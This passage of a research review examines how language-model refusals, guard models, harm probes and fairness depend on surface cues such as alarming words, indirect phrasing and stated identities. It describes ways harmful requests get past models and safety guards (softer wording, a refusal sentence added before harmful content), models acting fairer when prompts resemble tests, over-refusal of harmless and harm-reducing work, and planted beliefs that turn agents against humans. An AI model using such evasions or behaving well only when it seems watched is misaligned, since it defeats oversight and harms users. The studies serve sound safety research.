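The trigger words did seem to matter for harmless requests, but the 51-point difference probably overstates their effect. All the harmless requests with trigger words came from XSTest and all those without came from Alpaca, so the difference also includes the effects of any other differences between the two datasets.

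When a model refuses every harmful request, adding trigger words can't raise its refusal rate, so the comparison could miss a real effect. Kwon therefore repeated it with SmolLM2, a model that refuses less. SmolLM2's refusals depended a little on trigger words and much more on whether the request was harmful. It refused 66% of the harmful requests with trigger words and 59% of those without, but only 12% of the harmless requests with trigger words.

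Kwon, an independent researcher working alone, tested only two models, each with fewer than 2 billion parameters and far smaller than the leading ones. The requests without the listed trigger words may still have stated their harmful aim openly. The experiment therefore shows that these two models could refuse an overtly harmful request without those words, but not that they could recognise a harmful aim that the user only implied.

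### The effect of a single word

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmful requests that a model usually refused and replaced only the most alarming word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 8 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model.

The harmfulness of the models' answers, measured separately, rose less, by at most 4 points. A model can stop refusing and still give a useless or harmless answer, so fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more successful attacks.

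Substituting a harmless-sounding word was possible for only 64% of the harmful requests. For about a quarter, no such word had the same meaning. In those requests, the alarming word was more than a surface cue because it specified the harm the person wanted. An attacker who replaced it to disguise the request would also change the request's meaning.

The researchers also added an unrelated alarming word to harmful requests that the models had been answering, and refusals rose by 10 to 49 points. One model refused more often even on requests where it could point out the unrelated word when asked separately.

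Different alarming words seem to act through a shared signal. Zhang and colleagues found that these words shifted each model's activations in a similar direction just before it began its answer. Artificially adding this shift raised refusals by 4 to 39 points, and subtracting it removed 41% to 92% of the effect of an added alarming word. The experiments don't show that safety training created the signal, since the researchers didn't compare the models before and after that training.

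Vocabulary can affect a particular model much more strongly. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports a test with 150 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that used the same sensitive vocabulary for a different purpose. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters refused 98.7% of the harmful requests and 94.7% of the harmless ones. The test included no harmless requests without sensitive vocabulary, so the model might have been refusing almost everything. But after training designed to weaken the link between vocabulary and refusal, it still refused 98.0% of the harmful requests and only 32.7% of the harmless ones.

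### The same aim, stated less directly

A request can become less alarming without changing topic or setting if the person implies the aim instead of stating it. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested the effect of this using 647 harmful requests, each in a blunt, a direct and an indirect wording. AI judges and two human annotators checked that the aim stayed the same.

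Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the requests in their blunt wording, 71 in their direct wording and 340 in their indirect wording. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once in eight attempts, so these numbers are higher than the average rate of compliance. The main results also held for another model, Qwen3-32B.

An indirect request might be milder than the blunt original, and a model would then be right to answer it. To check this, Karne had two AI graders judge the answers by the standard of the original request. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them when the wording was softer. For 297 of these, both graders found at least one answer harmful.

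The objection is partly right. More innocent people probably use the indirect wording, so it is weaker evidence that the user means harm. This could justify refusing less often when the answer would help them and do little damage, but it is a poor reason to give anyone instructions that would serve the original harmful aim.

The experiment isolates the effect of wording better than one that removes the cues and changes the setting at the same time. But blunt requests usually contain more alarming words than indirect ones, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of vocabulary from the effect of how openly the aim is stated.

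### Whether models represent the harm

When a model answers a harmful request, its internal activations may or may not represent the request as harmful. Researchers try to determine which with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that whether a model refuses a request can differ from whether it represents the request as harmful. They compared activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the full prompt, which includes some formatting after the request. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, and at the end of the prompt by whether the model was going to refuse.

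The researchers then changed the model's activations directly while asking it whether harmless requests could cause harm. When they added the difference between typical activations for harmful and harmless requests, the answer changed from no to yes, but it generally stayed no when they added the difference associated with refusal. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model may internally classify a request as harmless and still refuse it. This would explain why Llama 2 refused questions about video games even after identifying them as such.

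A commenter on the researchers' summary objected that answering "no" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers accepted that their refusal signal may be shallow and may mainly make a model produce the words of a refusal. The result still separates harm from refusal, but it leaves open whether models represent a decision to decline.

Later work supports the separation. *HARC* (2026) found that harm and refusal directions carried over to five model families. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that probes could still detect harm at the end of the request in models whose refusals had weakened after further training on harmless data. The probes also worked on 202 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with the same number of words, so they weren't just measuring length, though they could still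 have been responding to vocabulary.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that harm probes relied heavily on surface patterns. The probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets they had learned from, but did much worse on other datasets. Probes trained on one set of harmful questions recognised between 0% and 7.5% of the requests in HarmBench, depending on the model. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually over 95% accurate on the original datasets, almost as good as the probes.

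To see what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful content of requests and kept the phrasing, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. A probe of Llama 3.1 recognised 99.5% of the harmful AdvBench requests but correctly classified only 20.6% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, the probe's accuracy on them rose to 96.0%. The probe had learned the typical phrasing of a harmful request. Alarming words also misled the probes, which wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions.

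These results are strong evidence against using such probes as safety monitors, but weaker evidence that the models fail to represent harm. A probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn shortcuts of its own even when the activations contain information about harm.

Training data with fewer shortcuts should therefore produce better probes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, where the same alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless questions, and tested each probe on a type of question left out of its training data. The comparison used AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

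| Test questions | Probes of four models | Best classifier using only the text |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unseen types | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.73 |
| OR-Bench | 0.67 to 0.84 | 0.64 |

On XSTest, the probes clearly detected more than vocabulary, but their advantage shrank on OR-Bench, which they were not trained on. At their default setting, they flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's harmful requests, 29% to 42% of its harmless but alarming ones, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Some of the apparent mistakes may instead be errors in OR-Bench's labels, which come from its moderation process.

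These models had not yet been trained as chatbots, so some information that separates harmful from harmless requests was available before they learned to refuse. This is what one would expect from mismatched generalization.

That information seems to be weaker when a user only implies the harm. Karne measured how harmful each request looked in Gemma's activations. The 344 requests that Gemma answered only in a softer wording scored 3.8 standard deviations lower in that wording than in the blunt one, where the standard deviation is that of ordinary harmless requests. Gemma seems to have answered these requests without fully detecting the harm.

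Kwon's probe, by contrast, gave harmful requests an average score of 0.983 with trigger words and 0.982 without them. The two findings are compatible if openly stating a harmful aim is enough to produce a strong harm signal but implying it is not.

Kwon also warns about measuring harm and refusal separately. In an earlier version of the study, Kwon found little overlap between the two signals on XSTest and concluded that refusal depended on something other than harm. Kwon withdrew the claim after realising that the model's mistaken refusals of alarming but harmless questions had lowered the overlap. Zhao and colleagues' conclusion is less vulnerable to this problem because they also changed the activations and observed different effects.

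### Guard models that share the weakness

Developers often add a guard model to catch what the main model misses. This works poorly if both respond to the same cues. Karne set four guards to flag 1% of ordinary harmless requests, then gave them the 647 harmful requests. The table shows how many each guard flagged and how many Gemma answered.

| Wording | Answered by Gemma | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | WildGuard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
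|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 12 | 94% | 99% | 99% | 76% |
| Direct | 71 | 77% | 89% | 88% | 74% |
| Indirect | 340 | 15% | 40% | 54% | 59% |

The guards were least likely to flag the wording that Gemma was most likely to answer. Of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in a softer wording, the best guard missed 153 and the worst missed 321. Combining the four guards with three monitors that read Gemma's activations didn't help, because extra layers add little when they miss the same requests. At the same rate of false alarms, the combination missed 184, more than the best guard alone.

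Karne tested whether bluntness itself influenced Qwen3Guard by measuring the average difference between the guard's activations for indirect and blunt requests, then adding this difference to its activations for indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The share of these requests that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%, although their text was unchanged. A random change of the same size had no effect. A difference measured only on harmless requests raised the share to 96%, which suggests that the guard treated blunt wording as a sign of harm. The experiment covered one guard and one way of altering its activations.

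Training can weaken the association, but the choice of examples matters. The table shows how Qwen3Guard performed on new requests after Karne trained it on different data. The harmful requests in this test were indirect ones that Gemma had answered.

| Requests in the added training data | Harmful indirect requests flagged | Harmless indirect requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% |
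| Harmful, original wording | 42% | 0.2% |
| Harmful, original wording, plus OR-Bench's harmless lookalikes | 4% | 0.0% |
| Harmful, in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% |
| Harmful and harmless, in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% |

Training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones is a common remedy for over-refusal, but here it made the guard miss almost every harmful request. The harmless requests came from OR-Bench and tend to be indirect, so the guard could learn that indirect requests are safe. When only the harmful examples were worded indirectly, it learned that indirect requests are harmful. It did best when each wording appeared in both harmful and harmless examples, because wording no longer predicted the label. Even then, the guard flagged 9.4% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 0.4% before training, because its harmless examples rarely contained alarming words.

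Guards that check a model's answers can also mistake harmful answers for safe ones. Most refusals are harmless, so a guard can learn that anything resembling a refusal is safe. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that two datasets used to train guards contain almost no counterexamples. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are labeled harmless. In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful.

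The researchers added a sentence of refusal to the start of harmful answers, leaving the harmful content in place. They tried three refusal sentences, and three neutral ones for comparison. The table shows the share of harmful answers that a guard had flagged but then passed after at least one of the sentences was added.

| Guard | Training data | Refusal added | Neutral sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
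| WildGuard | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner, small | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, large | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | Based on Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard initially flagged only 67.4% of the harmful answers. The most effective of the three refusals got more than half of those answers past it. The Aegis2 guards did much better in this comparison, perhaps because their training data includes many other kinds of safe answer, such as warnings and offers of alternative help. The guards also differ in other ways, so the training data may not explain the whole difference.

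WildGuard also predicts whether an answer is a refusal. In about 38% of the cases where an added refusal changed its verdict to harmless, it still classified the answer as complying, so it had not simply mistaken these answers for refusals. Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by suppressing a small set of components in each guard. Across seven guards, the average share of harmful answers that could get through with a refusal added at the start fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The change had little effect on the guards' ability to recognise real refusals.

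### Reconciling the results

Alarming words can be enough to cause a refusal, but models can also refuse without them. Kwon's larger effect was on harmless requests, where the words often seemed to produce a refusal by themselves. An openly harmful aim also produced refusals when the words were absent. Golchin and Wetter removed the alarming cues and changed the setting, so their models may have lost both reasons to refuse.

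Kwon's statistics show how this could work. A logistic regression adds up the evidence for refusal in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of refusal. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, harm added 5.12 and trigger words added 2.20. Starting from the 8% refusal rate for plain harmless requests, which is −2.44 in log-odds, these numbers give

harmless with trigger words: −2.44 + 2.20 = −0.24, or 44%

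harmful without trigger words: −2.44 + 5.12 = 2.68, or 93.6%

harmful with trigger words: −2.44 + 5.12 + 2.20 = 4.88, or 99.2%.

The alarming words add the same amount of evidence each time, but they raise the refusal rate by 36 points for harmless requests and by less than 6 for harmful ones. The results only approximate the rates Kwon observed, but they show why a cue can have a large effect in one test and almost none in another.

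If less direct wording made the harm harder to detect, so that the harm added only 2 (a number invented for illustration), the model would refuse 39% of the harmful requests without trigger words and 85% of those with them. On this account, vocabulary matters most when the harm is unclear, which is also when a restraint that depends on vocabulary is easiest to get past.

Alarming words seem to explain only part of Golchin and Wetter's result. Attack success on AdvBench rose by 84 points in their study, where both the cues and the setting changed, while replacing one word lowered refusals by at most 23 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, requests and measures, and some requests contain several alarming words.

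A better experiment would vary three things separately: whether a request contains alarming words, whether it states its aim openly, and whether its setting has changed. This gives eight versions of each request. Researchers would also need matching harmless requests, and models that refuse some but not all of the harmful ones. If vocabulary drives refusal, removing the alarming words should reduce it even when the aim and setting stay the same. Changing the setting should reduce refusal even when those words remain, if the setting matters more.

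Results for some newer models are encouraging but less specific. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. Greater caution alone wouldn't produce both improvements, so the model seems better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The improvement extended to serious cases where the danger came from the wider context instead of an explicit request. Opus 5 also did well on both counts, though Anthropic found that some of its answers in conversations about reducing harm were longer and more detailed than desirable. It remains unclear how much the newest models still depend on wording, because these evaluations don't compare different wordings of the same request, and the models that Karne and Zhang and colleagues tested for refusal had at most 32 billion parameters.

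## Fair treatment that depends on a stated identity

Early toxicity classifiers, which websites use to filter abusive comments, often flagged harmless comments in which someone mentioned being gay. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2020) explains that Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, gave higher toxicity scores to comments containing words such as "woman" and "gay". Its training data often mentioned these groups disrespectfully, so the words became cues for abuse, and websites censored people for writing about their own identity.

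*SS-BERT* (2021) describes research that found identity words appeared much more often in toxic training comments than in non-toxic ones. To balance the data, the researchers added harmless comments containing those words. Perspective's developers also built a later version to reduce the bias. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compared the two versions on 77,000 artificial sentences covering 50 identity terms and found that the later one was less biased but not free of bias.

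Filtering a language model's training data for toxicity can make such errors a larger share of what a classifier flags. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all texts an ordinary model wrote, but in 4.1% of those Perspective flagged. For a model trained on filtered data, it appeared in 30.2% of the flagged texts. One of the researchers read 50 texts and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

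### When identity is only implied

Developers have trained language models to avoid expressing prejudice, but this restraint often seems to depend on someone's identity being stated. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports that models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when race was explicit. When given only text in African American English, the models made associations more negative than any recorded in experiments with people. They were also more likely to give the dialect's speakers less prestigious jobs, and to convict them of crimes and sentence them to death in hypothetical cases. Training on human feedback did not remove this prejudice, and could widen the gap between how models described African Americans and how they judged speakers of the dialect.

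*Aligned but Blind* (2025) suggests one reason. In its test, models chose whether to associate "black" or "white" with negative things, so random choice would give "black" 50% of the time. A model without safety training chose "black" 64.1% of the time, and a safety-trained model chose it 91.4% of the time. When the prompts included racial names, the safety-trained model's figure fell to 38.5%. It had apparently treated "black" and "white" as colours until the names showed that the question was about race. Some of its associations may therefore reflect the use of black as a metaphor for evil, and these are weaker evidence of prejudice against people.

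Dialect is also an imperfect substitute for a label because it changes the wording of a request as well as what the request reveals about the speaker. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race with a label, a first name, a dialect or an earlier conversation, and measured how each cue changed the answers. The changes depended more on the type of cue than on the race it signalled. Their correlation was 0.98 between Black and White users when the type of cue was the same, but only 0.66 between different types of cue for the same race.

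*ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a test that implies identity through characteristics such as wrinkles, also warns that different cues can lead to different conclusions about the same group.

### Hiding the label in a puzzle

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tried to vary how a model learns someone's identity while keeping the identity and the decision the same. They adapted 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two options. In one, a teacher who has seen a friend and colleague bullying students must choose whether to report it. Human annotators marked which option would benefit the person described, in this case the bullying friend.

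The researchers gave the dilemmas to 14 models in three conditions. In the neutral condition, the prompt gave no information about identity. In the direct condition, it listed the gender and race of four people, called A, B, C and D. In the puzzled condition, the model had to work these out from clues such as "A and B have the same gender" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian". Each puzzle had only one solution. In the last two conditions, the researchers asked the model to assume that one of the four was the person described and choose an option.

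They compared each choice with the model's neutral decision on the same dilemma, using four measures:

- The favour rate is the share of decisions against the person in the neutral condition that switch to the person's benefit once the model has the identity.
- The against rate is the share of decisions for the person in the neutral condition that switch the other way.
- Net bias is the favour rate minus the against rate.
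- The Cue Visibility Gap is net bias in the direct condition minus net bias in the puzzled condition.

For example, these are the results for women from Ministral 8B, a small model made by Mistral:

| Condition | Favour rate | Against rate | Net bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity stated | 20.6% | 13.2% | +7.4 |
| Identity in a puzzle | 16.9% | 22.7% | −5.8 |

The gap is 7.4 − (−5.8) = 13.2 percentage points. Of this, 9.5 points come from the higher against rate and 3.7 from the lower favour rate.

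The main results use the hardest puzzles and leave out Command R7B, which gave no usable answer to most questions with stated identities. Across the other 13 models, hiding the label raised the against rate by 4.4 points on average and the favour rate by 0.9. The table shows the average net bias for each group and how many models became less favourable to it.

| Group | Identity stated | Identity in a puzzle | Less favourable models, of 13 | Sign test *p* |
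|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +2.8 | −0.9 | 11 | 0.022 |
| Men | +0.5 | −2.7 | 9 | 0.267 |
| Non-binary people | +3.1 | −0.5 | 9 | 0.267 |
| Muslim people | +2.2 | −0.9 | 10 | 0.092 |
| Asian people | +3.9 | +0.3 | 9 | 0.267 |
| Black people | +1.9 | −1.4 | 8 | 0.581 |
| Hispanic people | −0.1 | −5.1 | 8 | 0.581 |
| White people | +2.8 | −0.1 | 7 | 1.000 |

A sign test uses only the direction of each model's change. Its *p* value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if each direction were equally likely. Only the result for women has a *p* value below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the tests for the eight groups were independent, there would be about a 16% chance of at least one result this strong by luck. The consistent direction across groups is some further evidence, but the groups overlap because everyone in the experiment has both a gender and a race.

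Some models moved the other way. When the label was hidden, net bias rose by 4.0 points for GPT-4o, 2.0 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.4 for the largest Qwen model. GPT-4o's score for women rose from −1.1 to +6.8. Qwen3-VL 8B had the largest gap of the 13 models, at 10.6 points, compared with 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.2 for Gemini 3 Flash.

On the hardest puzzles, the models correctly identified both gender and race in at least 91% of cases, and nearly all the remaining answers were unreadable rather than wrong. Net bias was unchanged when the analysis included only correct solutions.

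### How much harm the gap measures

The average effect is modest. In the neutral condition, the models chose the option that benefited the person in only about a third of the dilemmas. So the 4.4-point rise in the against rate means roughly 1.5 more adverse decisions per 100, and the rise in the favour rate means about 0.6 more favourable ones.

A decision against the person is also not always harmful overall. In 64 of the 100 dilemmas, the person described had done something wrong, and the ethical choice didn't benefit them. Reporting the bullying teacher counts as a decision against that teacher, although it helps the students. The identity still shouldn't affect the choice, but a higher rate of decisions against the person doesn't by itself mean worse moral judgement.

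The gap also does not directly measure inequality between groups, because men and White people lost favour too when the models had to solve puzzles. The difference between the most and least favoured gender groups fell slightly, from 2.6 to 2.2 points, while the difference between racial groups rose from 4.0 to 5.4. On average, the models became somewhat harsher towards everyone, with the largest change for Hispanic people. This general harshness would matter to someone facing an adverse decision, but it is weaker evidence of discrimination than a growing difference between groups would be.

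### Whether the puzzle itself causes the shift

Solving a logic puzzle might disturb a model's decisions in general, even if the puzzle had nothing to do with identity. Shafiei and colleagues argue that such a disturbance would raise the favour and against rates together, whereas they found a rise mainly in the against rate. But when they removed the text describing each option's consequences, the favour rate rose by 2.8 points and the against rate by 3.6, which looks much more like a general disturbance.

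The effort of solving the puzzle doesn't fully explain the gap, because harder puzzles didn't always produce larger gaps. The average gap was 2.3 points for easy puzzles, 4.2 for intermediate ones and 3.5 for hard ones.

The researchers also ran two controls. The first replaced the labels with first names associated with each group. The second used the same names but added a hard puzzle about people's favourite numbers and letters, with the same structure as the identity puzzles. The table shows net bias for the six models that received both controls.

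| Model | Identity stated | Identity in a puzzle | Names only | Names and unrelated puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | +6.3 | −1.4 | +0.5 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.0 | −2.2 | −8.3 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | −5.0 | −16.0 | −22.3 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −4.8 | −10.2 | −4.3 | −5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +11.4 | +8.2 | −17.5 | +10.4 |
| Grok 4.1 | +7.6 | +1.5 | +9.4 | +10.1 |

For the three small models at the top, the unrelated puzzle reproduced 85% to 100% of the gap. Shafiei and colleagues accept that the effort of reasoning accounts for most of the effect in these models. The puzzle reproduced only 19% of the gap for DeepSeek and 33% for Gemini, and it had a slight effect in the opposite direction for Grok. The researchers conclude that the missing label is the main cause in the more advanced models.

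The control doesn't fully support that conclusion, because its prompts had no labels either. If a missing label were enough to make DeepSeek and Gemini biased against people, their net bias should have fallen clearly in the control too. Gemini's results are especially hard to explain. Replacing labels with names lowered its net bias by almost 29 points, but adding an irrelevant puzzle raised it nearly to its original level.

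Nine of the 14 models became less favourable when names replaced labels, and five became more favourable. GPT-OSS-20B, which had moved slightly in people's favour in the puzzle experiment, fell from −1.8 to −27.1. The experiments are good evidence that a model's decisions depend on how it learns someone's identity, but much weaker evidence that hiding a label has a consistent effect. Tonneau and colleagues' results also count against a consistent effect.

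### Whether models recognise a fairness test

Shafiei and colleagues call this pattern performative compliance. Many fairness tests state people's identities openly, and the researchers suggest that much safety training material does too. A model might therefore learn to be fair when a prompt resembles a test, and be less fair when the resemblance weakens.

Some related evidence suggests that signs of a test can change a model's behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values influence their answers. Adding a note that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced this influence, although most models gave little sign of suspecting a test without the note. The experiment didn't concern demographic groups, but it tested the effect of apparent evaluation much more directly than a logic puzzle can.

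A puzzle about the race and gender of four people called A, B, C and D is not much like a natural conversation, and may look even more like a test than a list of labels does. The experiment also can't distinguish a model that recognises a fairness test from one that has learned to be careful around certain words, which requires no awareness of being tested.

If safety training had taught models to be fair mainly in tests, we might expect models with more of it to have larger gaps. Shafiei and colleagues, using a rough three-level rating of each model's safety training, found that models with more of it tended to have smaller gaps, though the relationship was weak.

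Hiring experiments support part of the interpretation. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), four open models showed less than 2% bias on simple prompts like those in earlier tests. When the prompts included realistic details about a company, three leading models showed racial biases of 6% to 9%. A simple test can therefore miss bias that appears in realistic use. But the bias favoured Black and female candidates, so making the prompts less like a test did not make the models disadvantage the groups that fairness training usually aims to protect.

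A clearer experiment would use prompts that state someone's identity and prompts that only imply it, each with and without a note saying that the prompt is an evaluation. If models are fair because they recognise a test, the note should make them fairer even when the identity is only implied. If they react to the stated identity itself, the note should make little difference.

### Refusals that depend on the group

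For some models in the puzzle experiment, stating identities mainly affected whether they would answer. Command R7B gave no usable decision 91.3% of the time when identities were stated, but only 0.3% when they were in a hard puzzle. When asked whether a particular individual could be the person described, such as the bully, Gemma 2 9B failed to answer 99.2% of questions with stated identities and 1.5% with hard puzzles. Most other models answered nearly everything in both conditions.

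Refusal can also depend on which group a request names. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, adapted prompts from an existing dataset into 800 requests for demeaning content and inserted the names of 41 groups into each. Only the name changed, so the rest of the request couldn't explain differences in refusal. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 refused more often when the target was Mexican, Jewish or Muslim people than when it was French people or Taoists. Gemini and Llama also refused more often for transgender people than for men or women, but GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender. The lower refusal rates for some groups are missed harms, because the restraint is meant to block demeaning content about them too.

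Naming a group can also lead models to refuse work that would reduce harm. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hateful messages without the abuse while preserving their meaning. Depending on the model and dataset, the models refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of the messages, counting answers that added unnecessary moral advice. The researchers measured group differences with a bias ratio,

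*R* = (category's share of refused messages) / (category's share of all messages).

The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. If 10% of the messages concerned nationality, a ratio of 1.63 would mean that about 16% of the refused messages did.

These ratios don't isolate the effect of naming a group as cleanly as Khorramrouz and Levy's substitutions do. Refused messages also tended to be more toxic, so some categories may have had higher ratios because the abuse in them was worse. An AI model assigned the categories and judged the refusals, though its judgements agreed reasonably well with human reviewers' on a sample. Swearing seems to have mattered less, since only about 20% of the refused messages in one dataset contained any.

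A user's own identity can also affect the answer. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked Gemma 3 to complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. The model was 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail to complete the sentence when the user was described as Black instead of White. Nearly all the failures were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were explicit refusals, and the White user profile produced more of these than any other. The Qwen model they also tested never refused.

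The profile of a Black user produced 630 evasions. With no stated profile, instructions in African American English produced 116 and instructions in standard English produced 95. Most of the drop from 630 to 116 therefore probably came from removing the profile, although Haq and Saldías describe the dialect as bypassing safety filters.

Stating an identity sometimes made the answers vaguer too. In answers about a former US congressman, users described as Black or Singaporean tended to get phrases such as "legal trouble", while users writing in dialect learned of his conviction and prison sentence. The softer wording left out relevant facts, though it may spare someone offence.

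### How a label can protect people and deny them service

A model's reaction to a group's name can both prevent abuse of the group and make the model less useful to its members. Suppose, as an invented example, that naming a group adds 1 to the log-odds of refusal, whatever the request is for. A model that would otherwise refuse 50% of demeaning requests and 5% of harmless ones would then refuse 73% and 12.5%, respectively.

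If the group's name appears in 100 demeaning requests and 10,000 harmless ones, the label stops 23 more demeaning answers but blocks about 750 more harmless ones. Many of the harmless requests may come from group members asking about their own lives, or from moderators trying to remove abuse.

If a group's name doesn't change the model's odds of refusing, the group avoids unnecessary refusals but also gets no extra protection from demeaning requests. Making the model react less to every group's name would reduce both the unnecessary refusals and the protection. To keep the protection without the unnecessary refusals, the model has to respond to what the request would do to the group.

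## Restraint that depends on recognising a human

An AI agent may treat people differently from other AI systems. If it avoids harming someone only when it believes they are a person, that restraint depends on how it identifies people. It often can't see or hear anyone, so it has to rely on a line in its instructions, an account profile or a writing style, any of which can be missing or misleading.

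### Favouritism between arbitrary groups

People often favour their own group even when the groups have no history or conflict. Social psychologists have long studied this with minimal-group experiments, and Henri Tajfel published the classic ones in 1970. The researchers divide participants into meaningless groups, such as A and B, and ask each participant to share out points between two others. Participants know only which group each recipient belongs to, and they can't give points to themselves.

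Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, repeated this with 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each agent played a pupil at a boarding school. It divided points by choosing one of 13 columns in a payoff table, where the top number went to one recipient and the bottom number to the other. In the "equal penalty" version, column 1 gave 18 points to the member of the agent's own group and 6 to the outsider, and column 7 gave 12 to each. In every column *k* but the last, the agent's own group came out ahead by

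(19 − *k*) − (5 + *k*) = 14 − 2*k*.

In two other versions, favouring the insider cost the outsider roughly twice as much as the insider gained, or half as much.

When both recipients came from the same group, the agents chose columns near the middle, averaging between about 6.5 and 7.4. The table shows the average column when the recipients came from different groups, with lower numbers meaning more favouritism. Researchers can plant false beliefs about identity in an agent, and in the last three rows they had tried to make the agents believe that the "humans" were not human.

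| Other group | Double penalty | Equal penalty | Half penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4.67 | 4.17 | 2.84 |
| Described as human | 6.73 | 6.72 | 6.95 |
| Described as human, weakest attack | 6.53 | 6.38 | 6.16 |
| Described as human, strongest attack | 6.02 | 2.88 | 2.22 |
| Described as human, strongest attack with a defence | 6.89 | 6.96 | 6.70 |

With equal penalties, the agents gave their own group an average advantage of 5.7 points over other agents, but only 0.6 over humans. Under the strongest attack, the advantage rose to 8.2 points. The bias against other agents was statistically significant in all three versions, as was the bias under attack. With humans and no attack, the agents' choices did not differ significantly from those they made within a single group.

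Favouritism also raised the total in the half-penalty version, where the results look the most extreme. Column 1 gave the two recipients 19 and −14, for a total of 5, while the middle column gave each of them −2, for a total of −4. An agent that wanted the most points overall therefore had a reason to choose one end of the table, and group loyalty only had to affect which end it chose. The double-penalty version is a stricter test, because the agents favoured their own side even though doing so lowered the total.

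Wang and colleagues propose two defences. The first uses protected fields to store any identity information that a safeguard relies on. The system checks these fields at the start of each session and restores them if they have changed. The second screens text before an agent stores it. If the text makes an unverified claim about who is human, the system replaces the claim with a note that the agent can't tell. A small prototype of this screen removed the significant favouritism even under the strongest attack. The researchers present it as a demonstration rather than a complete defence, and they tested it only against their own attack. The screen could also discard true conclusions, for instance when an agent correctly works out that a supposed person is a bot but can't verify it.

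### A norm for humans, or a change of description

The researchers infer that the model has a bias towards the agent's own group, learned from human writing, and a separate learned norm that suppresses this bias only while the agent classifies the other party as human. If they are right, the restraint depends on cues that the other party is human, and the attack works by hiding those cues.

But the agents knew the other group only through a description, and the attack contradicted it. A model that simply fits its answers to the situation described in its text would also have changed its choices, without any norm about humans.

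The agents may instead have been acting out a rivalry between two groups of pupils, since the experiment was set in a school and they sometimes justified favouritism by saying that they wanted to support a classmate. A group of "humans" doesn't fit that story, but a group of teachers or visiting parents might not either. The researchers tried no other label, so the experiment can't show that the effect is specific to "human".

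The agents were also told that their own final result depended on how others allocated points, so an agent might have favoured its own group because the group might favour it in return. This possibility weakens the claim that a meaningless boundary was enough to cause the favouritism, though it doesn't explain why the human label removed it.

The size of the effects fits the two-part explanation only loosely. If the attack had only removed a restraint, favouritism should have returned to its level among agents. With equal penalties it went well past that level, to column 2.88 compared with 4.17 among agents. With double penalties it moved less than halfway back, to 6.02 compared with 4.67. So the planted beliefs seem to have had some other effect as well.

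Putting humans in the agent's own group and agents in the other could separate these explanations. A norm against disadvantaging humans would give the agent no reason to stop favouring its own group, but if the word "human" just makes a model more even-handed, the favouritism should still disappear. Repeating the original experiment with several other labels would show whether any unexpected group has the same effect.

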